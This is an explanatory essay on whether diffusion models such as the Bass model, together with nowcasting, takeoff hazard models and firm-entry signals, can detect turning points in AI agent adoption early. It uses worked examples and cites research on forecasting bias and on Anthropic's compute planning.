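# Can diffusion models and nowcasting catch turning points in AI adoption early?

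## What an adoption inflection is and what counts as catching it early

New technologies rarely spread at a steady pace. At first almost nobody uses them, then most eventual users adopt them within a few years, and then growth slows because few potential users remain. Adoption (the share of people or firms that use the technology at all) therefore follows a stretched S when plotted against time. Marketing researchers have modelled such curves since 1969, when Frank Bass published a formula for them. Macroeconomists have separate tools for estimating the current state of an economy before official statistics come out. Both kinds of tool are relevant to the companies that make and supply AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. These companies have to decide now how much growth to prepare for.

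A year's warning is most useful to people whose decisions take a year or more to carry out. A rapid rise in sales calls for heavy investment in production, distribution and marketing, which usually has a long lead time (Peres, Muller and Mahajan 2010, *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models*). *Will It Ever Fly?* (Golder and Tellis 1997) lists others who would benefit: managers deciding whether to keep backing a slow product, analysts who advise investors, and makers of complementary and competing goods. The managers Golder and Tellis spoke to had little idea that sales of successful new products tend to jump, and their forecasts were mostly straight lines.

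Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a current example. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that building or reserving a data centre takes one to two years. Revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion annualised, so the trend pointed to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If he bought enough computing power to match that trend and growth was only fivefold, the company would go bankrupt. He called this a "hellish demand prediction problem" and bought less than the trend implied. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, contrasted this caution with Amazon's plan to spend $200 billion in 2026.

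Then demand for two of Anthropic's agent products, Claude Code and Cowork, took the company by surprise, and it scrambled to line up capacity, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. By late October the worry was again that it had committed to too much. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's filing to go public shows commitments that would squeeze its margins badly if demand slowed. So a company that misses a takeoff loses customers, and one that acts on a false alarm can go out of business.

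### Takeoff, inflection point and saturation

The many S-curve models differ in symmetry, flexibility and timing. According to *Beyond Leaders and Laggards* (2025), a study of how off-grid communities adopt renewable energy, they all share a point where rapid growth starts, a later point where growth begins to slow, and a final levelling-off. The first is the takeoff, or elbow. The second is the inflection point in the strict sense, when new adoption per period peaks. The third is saturation, when the number of users nears its ceiling, the number who will eventually adopt.

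A hypothetical example shows how far apart these can be. A technology with a ceiling of 100 million users follows the Bass model, in which some people adopt independently and others imitate earlier adopters. The independent rate is 0.002 a year and the imitation rate is 0.5.

| End of year | Users so far (millions) | New users that year (millions) | Position on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.7 | |
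| 4 | 2.5 | 1.1 | takeoff during this year |
| 5 | 4.3 | 1.8 | |
| 8 | 17.8 | 6.3 | |
| 11 | 49.8 | 12.3 | inflection point |
| 14 | 81.8 | 8.7 | |
| 16 | 92.5 | 4.3 | saturation begins during this year |

The peak-time formula in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an inflection point at 11.0 years for these rates. Takeoff and saturation have to be set by convention. Takeoff is the point where users pass 1.7% of the ceiling, the average that *Will It Ever Fly?* reports for 16 household products launched after the Second World War. Saturation starts at 90%, a cut-off that *Strategic forecasting of internet of things technologies* (2023) applies to patent counts. Takeoff comes more than seven years before the inflection point, and the number of users grows almost thirtyfold in between.

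Real products show a similar gap between takeoff and the inflection point. Across 30 product categories, Golder and Tellis (2004) found that rapid growth typically lasted 8 years at 45% a year. In the invented example, new users per year grow by 43% a year on average between years 3 and 11. Real takeoffs are sharper than the one on the smooth curve, which should make them easier to spot. Golder and Tellis's earlier study found an average sales increase of more than 400% at takeoff, while new users in the invented example rise by only about 60% in year 4. Real growth is also less smooth. Sales sometimes peak soon after takeoff, fall into a trough that marketing researchers call a saddle, and only later pass the old peak. Mistaking that early peak for the inflection point would place the inflection years too early.

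In business, "inflection point" nearly always means the takeoff, when growth is about to speed up. Strictly, it means the point where growth starts to slow down. The takeoff is the one worth catching, because by the strict inflection point about half of the eventual users have already adopted, which is obvious without a statistical model.

Even so, the date of a takeoff depends on the rule used to define it. The patent study starts its growth stage at 10% of the ceiling. The invented technology reaches that level late in year 7, more than three years after it passes 1.7%. Anyone who claims to have caught a takeoff early therefore needs to have chosen the rule beforehand.

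### Adoption, intensity and spending

The curve above counts users, and users are only one of the things that can take off. Intensity of use is how much each adopter uses the technology, in hours, tasks, tokens or money. (A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, and suppliers bill by it.) Total spending combines the two with price:

spending = number of adopters × use per adopter × price per unit of use

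Suppose 10% of firms use AI agents both this year and next, but each of those firms goes from 1 million tokens a day to 20 million. Adoption is flat, but intensity rises twentyfold. If the price per token halves over the same period, spending rises tenfold. If the price falls by 95%, spending doesn't change.

This hardly mattered for the goods that diffusion researchers first studied. A household buys one refrigerator, so early sales nearly equal the number of new adopters. Once people buy again, sales exceed new adopters. Langrené and colleagues describe how Bass and Bass in 2001 had to separate first purchases from repeat purchases, because an earlier formula for successive product generations had combined them and hidden the growth in users. A service billed by the token is an extreme case of repeat purchase.

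The market for AI hardware in late 2026 looks like such a split. Martin (2026), in *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand*, reported that Intel had its fastest data-centre revenue growth in 15 years and still could not fill its orders for CPUs, the general-purpose processors that agents need in large numbers. An executive at a firm that installs Intel systems said that the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest clouds, would take everything on offer, but that his own enterprise customers were not yet building data centres for agents. His account shows Intel's orders filling up while those customers had yet to place theirs. It does not show that adoption was flat, because he is one unnamed source and his customers may well be renting agents from the same hyperscalers.

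Revenue has the same ambiguity. Yu (2026) reported in *Claude's growth surges, but US$895 billion compute burden clouds Anthropic IPO* that Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly twelve times the figure of a year earlier. More customers, heavier use by existing customers, or more expensive products could each produce that growth, and we can't separate these causes using total revenue alone. Counting users directly is also difficult because people disagree about what counts as using an agent.

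### Forecasts, nowcasts and leading indicators

Suppose a statistics office publishes, every March, the share of firms that used AI agents the previous autumn. An analyst who estimates in December what the March release will show is making a nowcast, which *Now-casting and the real-time data flow* (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2013) defines as a prediction of the present, the very near future and the very recent past. An estimate of the share for the autumn after next is a forecast. A leading indicator is another series that tends to turn before adoption does, perhaps the number of job advertisements that ask for experience with agents.

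Economists, unlike weather forecasters, don't know current conditions when they make a forecast, as Modugno, Reichlin and colleagues (2012) observe in *Nowcasting with Daily Data*. The first official estimate of a quarter's output comes out about a month after the quarter ends in the United States and Britain, and two to three weeks later than that in the euro area. A nowcast estimates that output from data that come out sooner, such as business surveys. Bańbura and colleagues report that forecasts of economic output beat a naive assumption of constant growth by a substantial margin only at very short horizons, chiefly for the current quarter. So a nowcast can show that a takeoff has started before the official figure does, but it is little help in predicting one that will start next year.

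A leading indicator looks further ahead, but it is less closely tied to what it is meant to predict. The usual way to turn one into a warning comes from research on currency crises. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, in *Leading indicators of currency crises*, set a threshold for each indicator and treated any reading beyond it as a signal that a crisis might follow within 24 months. Without a time limit, a permanent alarm would always be right eventually.

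### Why hindsight flatters every method

*Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data* (Croushore 2005) compares two versions of the US Commerce Department's index of leading indicators, a composite of series that were supposed to turn before the economy did. In the version available in September 1974, the index climbs more or less steadily, although a recession had begun in November 1973. The department later revised the underlying data and, more importantly, the method for combining them. In the December 1989 version, the index "predicts the recession nicely" over the same months of 1973 and 1974, so anyone who tested it on the 1989 figures would conclude that it had worked.

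Economists call the figures available at a given date a data vintage, and vintages can differ a great deal. Croushore tracks US output growth in the first quarter of 1977 through 108 vintages. The figure was 5.2% in the first release, as high as 9.6% in vintages from 1981 and 1982, and 4.9% in recent ones. A model fitted in 1982 and another fitted in 2004 would have used different figures for the same period.

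In *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* (2019), Boonman, Jacobs and colleagues estimated two standard warning models on 15 emerging economies over 1991 to 2010. They then used the models to flag crises from 2011 to 2017, once with the latest revised data and once with only the forecasts that analysts had at the time. The warnings were worse with the forecasts. The paper also cites an older criticism that researchers choose their indicators after seeing which ones moved before past crises.

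Technology adoption adds two problems. The first is that diffusion researchers often start their data at the takeoff, as *Will It Ever Fly?* points out, and the 31 product categories in that study were all successes. Such a sample can show how long successful products take to reach takeoff, but it can't be used to count false alarms because it includes no product whose sales jumped and then collapsed. The second is that an observer doesn't know how many people will eventually adopt. Every percentage in the table above depends on knowing that the final number is 100 million. An observer who sees 2.5 million users in year 4 can't tell whether they are 2.5% of a market of that size or half of a market of 5 million.

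### The test: lead time and false alarms

A fair test uses only what an observer could have known at the time. It first fixes the date when a widely read public statistic settled whether the inflection had happened, such as an official survey showing that a large share of the population already used the technology. It then runs the method forward through the data as first published and records the earliest date on which the method would have given a signal. The signal is dated to the day the data came out, so sales for January to March that a firm reported in May give a signal in May. The lead time is the gap between the signal and the settling date. If the survey appeared in March 2015 and the signal in June 2013, the lead time is 21 months.

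Choosing the settling date involves judgement, and a late date makes every method look better by adding the same amount to its lead time. A poor choice therefore distorts comparisons between methods less than it distorts the lead times themselves. The length of the lead time still matters, because Amodei gives one to two years for a data centre, and three months' notice would have been of little use.

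Lead time alone is a poor test, because a method that signals constantly will always be early. The test must also count false alarms, which are signals that no takeoff follows. Boonman and colleagues sort each signal or absence of a signal into one of four categories: correct signals, false alarms, missed events, and correct silences. One common score, the noise-to-signal ratio, is the share of non-events that set off a false alarm divided by the share of events that were correctly signaled. An indicator that scores 1 or more has no predictive value.

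Suppose a method monitors 20 promising technologies, 5 of which later take off. It signals a takeoff for 4 of those 5 and for 3 of the 15 that fail. Its noise-to-signal ratio is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 0.25, which looks good, and 4 of its 7 alarms are right. If the same method monitors 100 technologies and still only 5 take off, it should again catch 4, but it will also signal a takeoff for about 19 of the 95 failures. The ratio is still 0.25, but more than four in five alarms are now wrong. How much to trust a signal therefore depends on how rare takeoffs are among the technologies monitored, and people tend to forget the failures when they list those technologies.

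Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Researchers who study financial crises often argue that missing a crisis is worse than a false alarm, so they accept an indicator that gives more false alarms. A buyer of computing power in Amodei's position has reason to prefer an indicator that gives fewer, even if it misses more turning points, because buying too little loses customers but buying far too much ends the company. A government planning how to regulate agents, or a firm deciding whether to retrain its staff, might reasonably accept more false alarms.

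## The Bass model and what it can learn from early data

Deciding how much capacity to build for a new technology requires a forecast of its adoption, and forecasters have most often used the Bass model. *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (Bass, 1969) assumes that a person's chance of buying a product for the first time depends on how many people have already bought it. Bass tested the resulting curve on the sales histories of eleven consumer durables, and it predicted the size and date of the sales peak well. But a forecaster working early in adoption has only the beginning of the curve, which shows how fast adoption is growing and very little about where it will stop.

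The model counts each adopter once, so it describes adoption and leaves out intensity of use.

### From a hazard rate to an S-curve

Let F be the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t. The hazard rate is the chance, per unit of time, that someone who has not yet adopted does so now. Bass made it a straight line:

hazard rate = p + qF

The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which people adopt on their own account. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how strongly existing adopters draw in others. Only the remaining share, 1 − F, can still adopt, so

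dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Multiplying F by the ceiling m gives the number of adopters. Early on, the first factor grows while the second stays close to 1, so adoption speeds up. Later, the second factor shrinks faster than the first grows, so adoption slows.

To solve the equation, divide both sides by (p + qF)(1 − F) and integrate from F = 0 at launch. This gives

(p + qF)/(1 − F) = p·e^((p+q)t)

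and rearranging for F gives the closed form:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)·e^(−(p+q)t))

The equation also gives the peak in new adoption. Expanding it gives dF/dt = p + (q − p)F − qF², a parabola in F that peaks at F = (q − p)/(2q). Substituting this value into the equation before the closed form reduces its left side to q, so q = p·e^((p+q)t), and the peak comes at t = ln(q/p)/(p + q). If q is smaller than p, new adoption falls from the first day and there is no peak to forecast.

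With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year, about 3% of eventual users adopt per year in the first months. New adoptions per year peak after ln(q/p)/(p + q), or about 6.2 years, when 46% of eventual users have adopted. At that point, someone who has not yet adopted has about a 20% chance per year of doing so. New adoptions per year rise most steeply about halfway to the peak, at 3.0 years, when 15% of eventual users have adopted.

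The timing depends heavily on p. With p at 0.003 and the same q, the peak comes after 12.6 years.

### Fitting the curve

Bass used ordinary least squares. If S is the number of users so far, the multiplied-out equation becomes

new users next year = pm + (q − p)S − (q/m)S²

A regression of each year's new users on S and S² gives three coefficients, from which p, q and m can be calculated. The method is quick, but it treats a year's total as the rate at one instant, and Langrené and colleagues cite evidence that it tends to underestimate q.

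Schmittlein and Mahajan (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for an Innovation Diffusion Model of New Product Acceptance*, treated each adoption as a random draw from the curve. The chance that an eventual adopter buys in year t is F(t) − F(t − 1), and the maximum likelihood estimates are the parameters that make the actual yearly counts most probable. Maximum likelihood did better than ordinary least squares on eight product innovations, and it also provides standard errors. Many researchers now prefer nonlinear least squares, which fits m[F(t) − F(t − 1)] to yearly sales by minimising the squared errors.

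Boswijk and Franses (2005), in *On the Econometrics of the Bass Diffusion Model*, simulated two standard ways of fitting the model and found that both seriously overstate the precision of their estimates, so their standard errors are not fully reliable. The paper's own version of the model also forecast 12 series on the spread of compact discs more accurately.

There is a method for pencil and paper too. Dividing the least-squares equation by S gives the growth rate of the user base:

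growth rate = pm/S + (q − p) − (q/m)S

Once independent adopters are a small part of the total, the first term becomes negligible, and the growth rate falls in a straight line as the number of users rises, reaching zero at the ceiling, m. A forecaster can therefore plot the growth rate against the number of users, fit a line to the points, and read off m where the line reaches zero.

Estimating the ceiling by extending a line through the growth rates to zero works badly early on. For the hypothetical technology from the previous section, with p = 0.002, q = 0.5 and a ceiling of 100 million users, the growth rate is 51% a year at 5 million users and 47% at 10 million. A line through those two points reaches zero at 62 million users, and a line through the points at 10 and 20 million reaches zero at 88 million. Both estimates are too low because the first term of the growth rate, pm/S, also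 falls as users accumulate, which makes the early line steeper than saturation alone would.

### Prices, successive generations and lopsided curves

Bass, Krishnan and Jain added prices in 1994 by multiplying the hazard rate by a term that depends on the percentage change in price. If the price falls by the same percentage every year, this term is constant and the curve is an ordinary Bass curve with a larger p and q. They use this to explain why the simple model fits so many products without price data. But a forecaster who fits the simple model can then mistake growth from falling prices for growth from imitation, and the forecast will be too high once prices stop falling. The model with prices avoids this error only if the forecaster can predict prices.

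Norton and Bass modeled successive product generations in 1987. Each generation has its own adoption curve, and each new one attracts new users as well as taking users from the last. Sales of the old generation may therefore fall because users are switching, even while the market as a whole is still growing.

The third change relaxes the Bass model's assumption that sales fall after the peak in a mirror image of their rise. Under that assumption, fitting the rise also determines the fall. The gamma/shifted Gompertz model, which Bemmaor proposed in 1994, allows asymmetry by letting people differ in how inclined they are to buy. It includes the Bass model as a special case and can produce a long tail of late adopters or a sharp finish. Its extra parameter has to be estimated from early data along with the other three.

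### Why early data hide the ceiling

In the Bass model, new users per year equal (pm + qS)(1 − S/m), where S is the number of users so far and m is the eventual number. Without a ceiling they would equal pm + qS, where pm is the number of independent adopters per year at the start. So when 5% of eventual users have adopted, the ceiling reduces new users per year by only 5%. To estimate m early, a forecaster has to measure that small reduction.

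The table compares the hypothetical technology with a second one that has the same q and starts with the same 200,000 independent adopters a year, but has twice the ceiling.

| Year | New users, ceiling 100 million (millions) | New users, ceiling 200 million (millions) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.13 | 1.14 | 2% |
| 5 | 1.81 | 1.86 | 3% |
| 6 | 2.84 | 2.99 | 5% |
| 7 | 4.34 | 4.75 | 9% |
| 8 | 6.34 | 7.34 | 16% |
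| 9 | 8.70 | 10.94 | 26% |

In year 5 the two differ by 3%, a gap that one good holiday season could produce. By year 8 the gap is obvious, but the smaller technology already has 18 million users and is three years from its peak.

Steady early growth can rule out a low ceiling but not a high one. If the ceiling were 5 million, the growth rate would have roughly halved by the time 2.5 million people had adopted, and the slowdown would show in the sales figures.

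Even the minimum is uncertain, because the forecaster doesn't know q either. In the early data, a curve with a slightly higher q and a lower ceiling nearly matches one with a lower q and a higher ceiling, so very different pairs of values fit about equally well. Statisticians call this an ill-conditioned problem.

### How far the estimates drift

*Peak sales time prediction in new product sales* (Krishnan, Feng and Jain, 2023) quotes Bass's own account of the model's most famous early forecast. In 1966, with three years of sales data, he predicted that colour television sales would peak in 1968 at 6.7 million sets. Sales did peak that year, at slightly under 6.7 million, while the industry had built capacity for 14 million picture tubes. The forecast supports the model, but it is one case, and people remember it because it was right. Three yearly figures are also just enough to estimate the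 model's three parameters, which leaves no data to check the fit.

In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) noticed that published estimates of the ceiling often lie close to the number of adopters in the last year of data, which would be an odd coincidence if the estimates were sound. They fitted the model to data on twelve innovations by nonlinear least squares and refitted it as they added later observations. On average, when cumulative adoption rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%, the estimate of q fell by 10% and the estimate of p rose by 15%. If that pattern held while the number of adopters doubled, the estimated ceiling would rise by about 40%.

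To test whether that drift meant the Bass model was wrong for those products, Van den Bulte and Lilien simulated data from a true Bass curve, added noise and fitted the model again. The estimates drifted by about the same amounts. The bias was larger when the data were noisier, the series was shorter or adoption was further from its ceiling. In conditions typical of marketing data, estimates of m and p could be 20% too low and estimates of q 30% too high. The researchers attributed the drift to ill-conditioning. When they added parameters to make the model more flexible for six innovations, the drift got larger.

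Applied to the worked example, those biases would turn p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 into 0.024 and 0.494, with a ceiling 20% too low. The forecast peak would come at 5.8 years instead of 6.2, with peak sales within 2% of the truth, but forecast sales after the peak would be too low. These are average errors, and any single fit can miss by much more.

Krishnan and colleagues measured how far off the Bass model's predicted peak dates were. They took 18 products, from the cordless phones of the 1980s to smartphones, and fitted the model to the first five years of sales, then the first six, and so on up to the peak. They dropped 16 of the resulting 146 data sets because the fit would not converge or because sales had stayed flat and then jumped. Early forecasters would most like help with that second case. For the other 130, they compared the strength of the trend with the size of the noise. When the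 trend was too weak relative to the noise, the predicted peak date was likely to be wrong by around 50%. Predictions from longer series were more accurate. For the iPhone, the predicted peak kept moving, from 4.5 years after launch with data up to 2011 to 9.0 years with data up to 2018.

Forecasters can't correct the Bass model's early estimates of the ceiling by always raising them, because the estimates can be too high or too low. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, showed this using data simulated from the gamma/shifted Gompertz model and 12 real adoption series. Where adoption had a longer tail of late adopters than the Bass model allows, the estimated ceiling fell as later data came in. Where the curve was skewed the other way, the estimate rose. Forecasters can't tell from the early years which kind of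 curve they have.

Their forecasts on the real series are also a reason to be wary of more elaborate models. The gamma/shifted Gompertz model beat the Bass model one step ahead, but its accuracy declined faster at two and three steps. In other studies that Krishnan and colleagues review, models with two or three parameters generally forecast better than models with four.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted a Bass curve to the early part of its data on rooftop solar panels. The curve missed the number of adopters in later quarters by 47% on average, while a model of households that weigh buying now against waiting missed by 16%. The paper attributes the Bass model's poor result to diffusion being at too early a stage to show an S-shape. The fitted values, p = 0.0005 and q = 0.046 a quarter, imply a peak about 24 years after the start, so the model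 was extrapolating over decades from data that had barely begun to curve.

### A mathematical limit

A better way of searching for the best fit helps when the usual methods get stuck on a poor one. Langrené and colleagues cite a 2004 comparison in which genetic algorithms, which repeatedly mutate and combine candidate solutions, outperformed other methods when only data from before the peak were available. But a better search can't add information to the data, and in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020) worked out how much information the data contain.

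The analysis treats adoption as a random process in which people adopt one at a time, with random gaps between them. It assumes that q and the initial number of independent adopters per year are known exactly and that only the ceiling, N, is unknown, which makes the forecaster's job easier than it really is. The result covers any unbiased estimator, meaning any method that is right on average, and applies while adopters are still a small fraction of N.

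The proof adds up the information about N from each adoption. After k people have adopted, the expected wait for the next adoption depends on N only through the factor 1 − k/N. A single wait is a very noisy measure of the average wait, so it gives only about (k/N)² of information about the ceiling N, relative to N's size. The total over the first n adopters is roughly n³/(3N²). By the Cramér–Rao bound, the squared relative error of any unbiased estimate of N is at least about 3N²/n³, so the error stays large until n is around N^(2/3).

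That number of people can be tiny compared with N and still take a long time to reach. If adoption starts with one person and grows exponentially, reaching N^(2/3) people takes about two-thirds as long as approaching N. Baek and colleagues proved that when p is small enough, nobody can estimate the ceiling until at least two-thirds of the way to the peak in new adoption. In the worked example that would be at 4.1 years, when just over 24% of eventual users have adopted, and more than a year after sales accelerated fastest.

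The theorem does not cover the worked example, though. The two-thirds result needs p/q to shrink at least as fast as 1/N as the market grows, so that practically everyone adopts by imitation. In the example, p is 8% of q. If that ratio stays fixed, the fraction of the time to the peak needed to reach N^(2/3) adopters falls towards zero as the market grows. A market of 100 million people reaches that level, about 215,000 adopters, within the first month.

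The bound is therefore very weak for mass-market products. It accounts only for the randomness of individual decisions, which averages out over millions of people, while a price cut, a shortage or a good Christmas affects everybody at once. Suppose that yearly sales of the technology with the 100 million ceiling vary at random by 10% around the curve, and that the forecaster knows q and the initial number of independent adopters. A rough calculation on the same principle gives a typical error in the ceiling of about 80% after year 7, 47% after year 8 and 17% after year 10, a year before the peak. In this case, ordinary noise means the forecaster has to wait even longer than the theorem requires.

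Baek and colleagues also tested the bound on 100 randomly chosen Amazon electronics products, each with more than four years of reviews, using weekly review counts in place of sales. They fitted the model to progressively more of each product's data and treated the fit to the whole series as the true answer. The average errors stayed above the theoretical minimum and followed it closely as they shrank, even though p, q and N all had to be estimated. But these were small markets, with roughly 10,000 reviews at most, where the randomness of individual decisions matters most, so the test does not show how the bound fares for a product with millions of buyers.

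### Ways around the missing ceiling

A method can get around the theorem by using information from outside the adoption data or by accepting some bias, and borrowing p and q from similar products does both. In *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990) collected 213 applications from 15 articles and related the estimates to the type of innovation, the country and the estimation method. They then proposed a Bayesian scheme that starts from values typical of similar products and adjusts them as the new product's sales come in.

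Borrowed values are useful before launch and in the first few years, when a fitted model may not converge. But they vary. The course notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion* put the mean q between 0.38 and 0.53, and raising q from the bottom of that range to the top moves the peak in the worked example from 6.2 years to 5.1. Published values also come mostly from products that succeeded, so a forecaster who borrows them has already assumed a takeoff. They also do little to help estimate the ceiling. In the calculation with 10% noise, the forecaster knew q exactly, but the estimate of the ceiling was still 47% out after year 8.

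An outside estimate of the ceiling, m, addresses the main problem. A technical note from DecisionPro explains that when m is known, nonlinear least squares can estimate p and q directly. Baek and colleagues measured the benefit on flu seasons, where a similar model describes infections. Two-thirds of the way to the peak, about half of their forecasts of its size were wrong by more than 50%. When they gave the model the size of the effective population, only a little over a tenth were that far off. The effective population is roughly everyone the flu could reach whose infection would be recorded, and it corresponds to the ceiling in the Bass model. This result is a best case, because they took the population size from a fit to the completed season.

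*The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* estimates the ceiling on Covid-19 infections in real time. It uses regions where infections had already peaked to estimate the ceiling in regions with similar populations where infections were still rising. For forecasts made far ahead of the target date, this was much more accurate than fitting each region alone. The journal version also analyzes how large an antibody survey would have to be to improve the estimates. For a technology, a forecaster could similarly estimate the ceiling from countries or industries that adopted early, or from a survey of how many firms have any use for the technology.

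Such an estimate can be far off, and early sales will not correct it, for the same reason they could not provide it. Doubling the ceiling in the table's example moves the peak from 11.0 years to 12.4, so a bad estimate of m still gives a fair idea of when growth will turn down, but a very bad idea of how many users there will be.

The other option is to give up on pinning down the ceiling and forecast only a short way ahead. In the table, a forecaster at the end of year 4 who picked the wrong one of the two ceilings would be at most 5% wrong about year 6. Much of the literature scores models on forecasts one step ahead, where they look best. Filtering methods, which re-estimate p, q and m each time a new figure arrives, suit short-range forecasting, as does averaging the forecasts of several simple models. Two years is roughly the right horizon for a company that needs one to two years to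 build a data centre, provided that adoption is still at a few percent of its ceiling. Relying on short forecasts is much riskier when adoption is at 25% of its ceiling, and the company may not know which of these stages it is in.

A short-range forecast from a Bass curve also depends on growth continuing much as it has. In the model, sales rise smoothly from launch. Many real products instead sell slowly for years and then jump, and a curve fitted during the slow years will predict that slow sales continue.

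## Detecting a sales takeoff

No single Bass curve fits both the jump in sales at takeoff and the growth after it. While adopters are still few, new adoption in the model grows by a factor of at most about e^q a year, which is 65% growth when q is 0.5. *Will It Ever Fly?* reports an average jump of more than 400%, which would require a q of at least 1.6, three times the top of the usual range. With q that high, adoption would rise from 1.7% to 90% of the ceiling in about four years, half the time that rapid growth typically lasts.

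This is probably one reason why diffusion researchers often start their data at the takeoff. Doing so improves the fit, but the resulting model can't predict when a takeoff will come. In *Research on Innovation*, Hauser, Tellis and Griffin (2006) counted more than 700 estimates and applications of the Bass model. They concluded that forecasters can estimate the model only after seeing both the takeoff and the later slowdown, when it mostly describes the past.

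### A threshold and a hazard model

Golder and Tellis needed a rule for dating takeoffs before they could predict them. Percentage growth alone is not enough, because a product that goes from 1,000 units to 4,000 has quadrupled without reaching many people, while a product that already sells in large numbers may take off with a much smaller percentage rise. So they drew one curve, used for all product categories, that sets how much growth counts as a takeoff at each level of base sales. A category takes off in the first year its growth crosses the curve.

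Suppose, using invented figures, that the curve sets the growth needed for takeoff at 400% for a product that sold 10,000 units last year and at 100% for one that sold 200,000. A product that grows from 10,000 units to 30,000, or by 200%, has not taken off, while one that grows from 200,000 to 500,000 has, even though its growth is only 150%.

The rule picked the right year in more than 90% of the categories in the study. It would probably do somewhat worse on new ones, because Golder and Tellis developed it on those categories. It was also built for yearly sales of household goods, so applying it to subscriptions or tokens would require a new curve drawn from other products' histories. The rule can't predict a takeoff, only detect it after the year is over. A takeoff in 2026 would show up in early 2027, which is still early if eight years of rapid growth follow.

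For prediction they used a hazard model. In the Bass model the hazard is a person's chance of adopting. Here it is the chance that a whole product category takes off this year, given that it has not done so yet. The course notes *Take-off Disruption* give the formula:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βz)

The baseline, h₀(t), is the chance of takeoff at a given age for a standard product. The variables z describe the category at that time, mainly its price, its market penetration (the share of households that own it) and its year of introduction. The weights β set how much each variable raises or lowers the chance. They are the same for every category, which is questionable according to the notes because it implies that a price cut works as well for dishwashers as for video recorders.

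To get a date from such a model, a forecaster multiplies together the yearly chances of *not* taking off and finds the first year when the result falls below 50%. Suppose the yearly chances of takeoff over the first five years are 5%, 8%, 12%, 17% and 22%. The probability that the product has not yet taken off is 95% after one year, 64% after four and just under 50% after five, so the forecast is year 5. If a faster fall in price made each yearly chance 1.5 times as large, the probability would drop below 50% in year 4.

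Price and penetration were both strongly related to takeoff. The post-war categories used for the 1.7% average took off six years after introduction on average, when the price had fallen to 63% of its launch level. Many takeoffs came at nominal prices near $1,000, $500 or $100. Pre-war categories had taken 18 years to take off. Some of the difference may come from the sample, because a product launched in 1985 that would need 20 years to take off could not have counted as a success in 1997.

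When Golder and Tellis used the model one year ahead, it missed the takeoff date by an average of 1.2 years, compared with 1.9 years at a product's introduction. They call this a tremendous improvement on assuming that takeoff comes after six years. But with an average error of 1.2 years, a takeoff forecast for next year could easily be under way already or be two years off, which is too imprecise for timing the construction of a data centre. These averages measure only timing errors for products that did take off, so they leave out false alarms.

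The six-year average would also be the wrong baseline for a new product in another country. Marketing researchers later adapted the threshold rule to 137 product launches in 10 categories across 16 European countries. *Global Takeoff of New Products* (Chandrasekaran and Tellis, 2008) covered 16 products in 31 countries, or 430 combinations of product and country. In that sample, the time to takeoff varied substantially between rich and developing countries, between products for work and products for fun, and over calendar time. Takeoff was fastest in Japan and Norway.

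### Firm entry as an earlier signal than price

Falling prices can suggest a takeoff years before it happens, as they did with personal computers. *Creating Growth in New Markets* (Bayus, Kang and Agarwal, 2007) reports that the personal computer's inflation-adjusted price fell by an average of 20% a year from 1974 to 1982. At that rate, it would have dropped below 63% of the launch price, Golder and Tellis's average at takeoff, by 1977. Sales took off in 1982, when they rose by 291% to more than 3 million units, so an observer who used that average as a trigger would have been five years early.

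In *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* (2002), Agarwal and Bayus proposed a different signal. They fitted a hazard model to 30 consumer and industrial innovations launched in the United States over about 150 years, and the entry of new firms explained the timing of takeoffs better than any other factor, price included. The number of competing firms rose before sales did in all 30 markets, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?*

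Their explanation is that the first version of a new product is usually primitive. Each entrant improves it or adapts it to a niche, and together they build sales channels and infrastructure, such as the roads and petrol stations that cars needed. A large company's arrival can also persuade suppliers and buyers that the market is real. Competition may lower prices, but it need not, and sales of turbojet engines took off while prices were rising.

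Here are some of the 30 markets, with figures from Bayus and colleagues:

| Market | Slow years before takeoff | Most firms at any time in those years | New entrants as a share of all firms, yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner | 1911–1933 | 20 | 13% |
| Dishwasher | 1915–1944 | 10 | 5% |
| Home video recorder | 1974–1979 | 6 | 29% |
| Personal computer | 1974–1981 | 93 | 40% |
| Mobile phone | 1983–1985 | 26 | 65% |
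| Compact disc player | 1983–1984 | 8 | 81% |

Markets with high entry took off sooner. In the 2007 paper's hazard model, an increase of ten percentage points in the last column multiplies the yearly chance of takeoff by almost five. Part of this may be arithmetic, because every firm in a market's first year is a new entrant. If the first year counts, a market that takes off after two years averages at least 50% however few firms join later, while one that takes 23 years has 22 more years to dilute the first year's 100%. The model partly avoids this problem by using entry figures predicted from other variables, mainly patent growth. But a cumulative patent count also grows fastest in percentage terms at the start, so the patent measure may also be higher for markets that took off quickly.

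The 2007 paper also models how price and entry affect each other. In one equation, entry depends on the change in price, the growth of patents and the cost of research and development. In the other, the change in price depends on entry, the share of large firms and the cost of research. The paper first predicts entry and the change in price from outside factors, then uses those predictions in the two equations. It finds that entry drives prices down and that fast-falling prices discourage entry, because potential entrants see little profit left. After accounting for these two-way effects, it finds that price cuts went with slightly *later* takeoffs, though the direct effect of price was too small to distinguish from zero.

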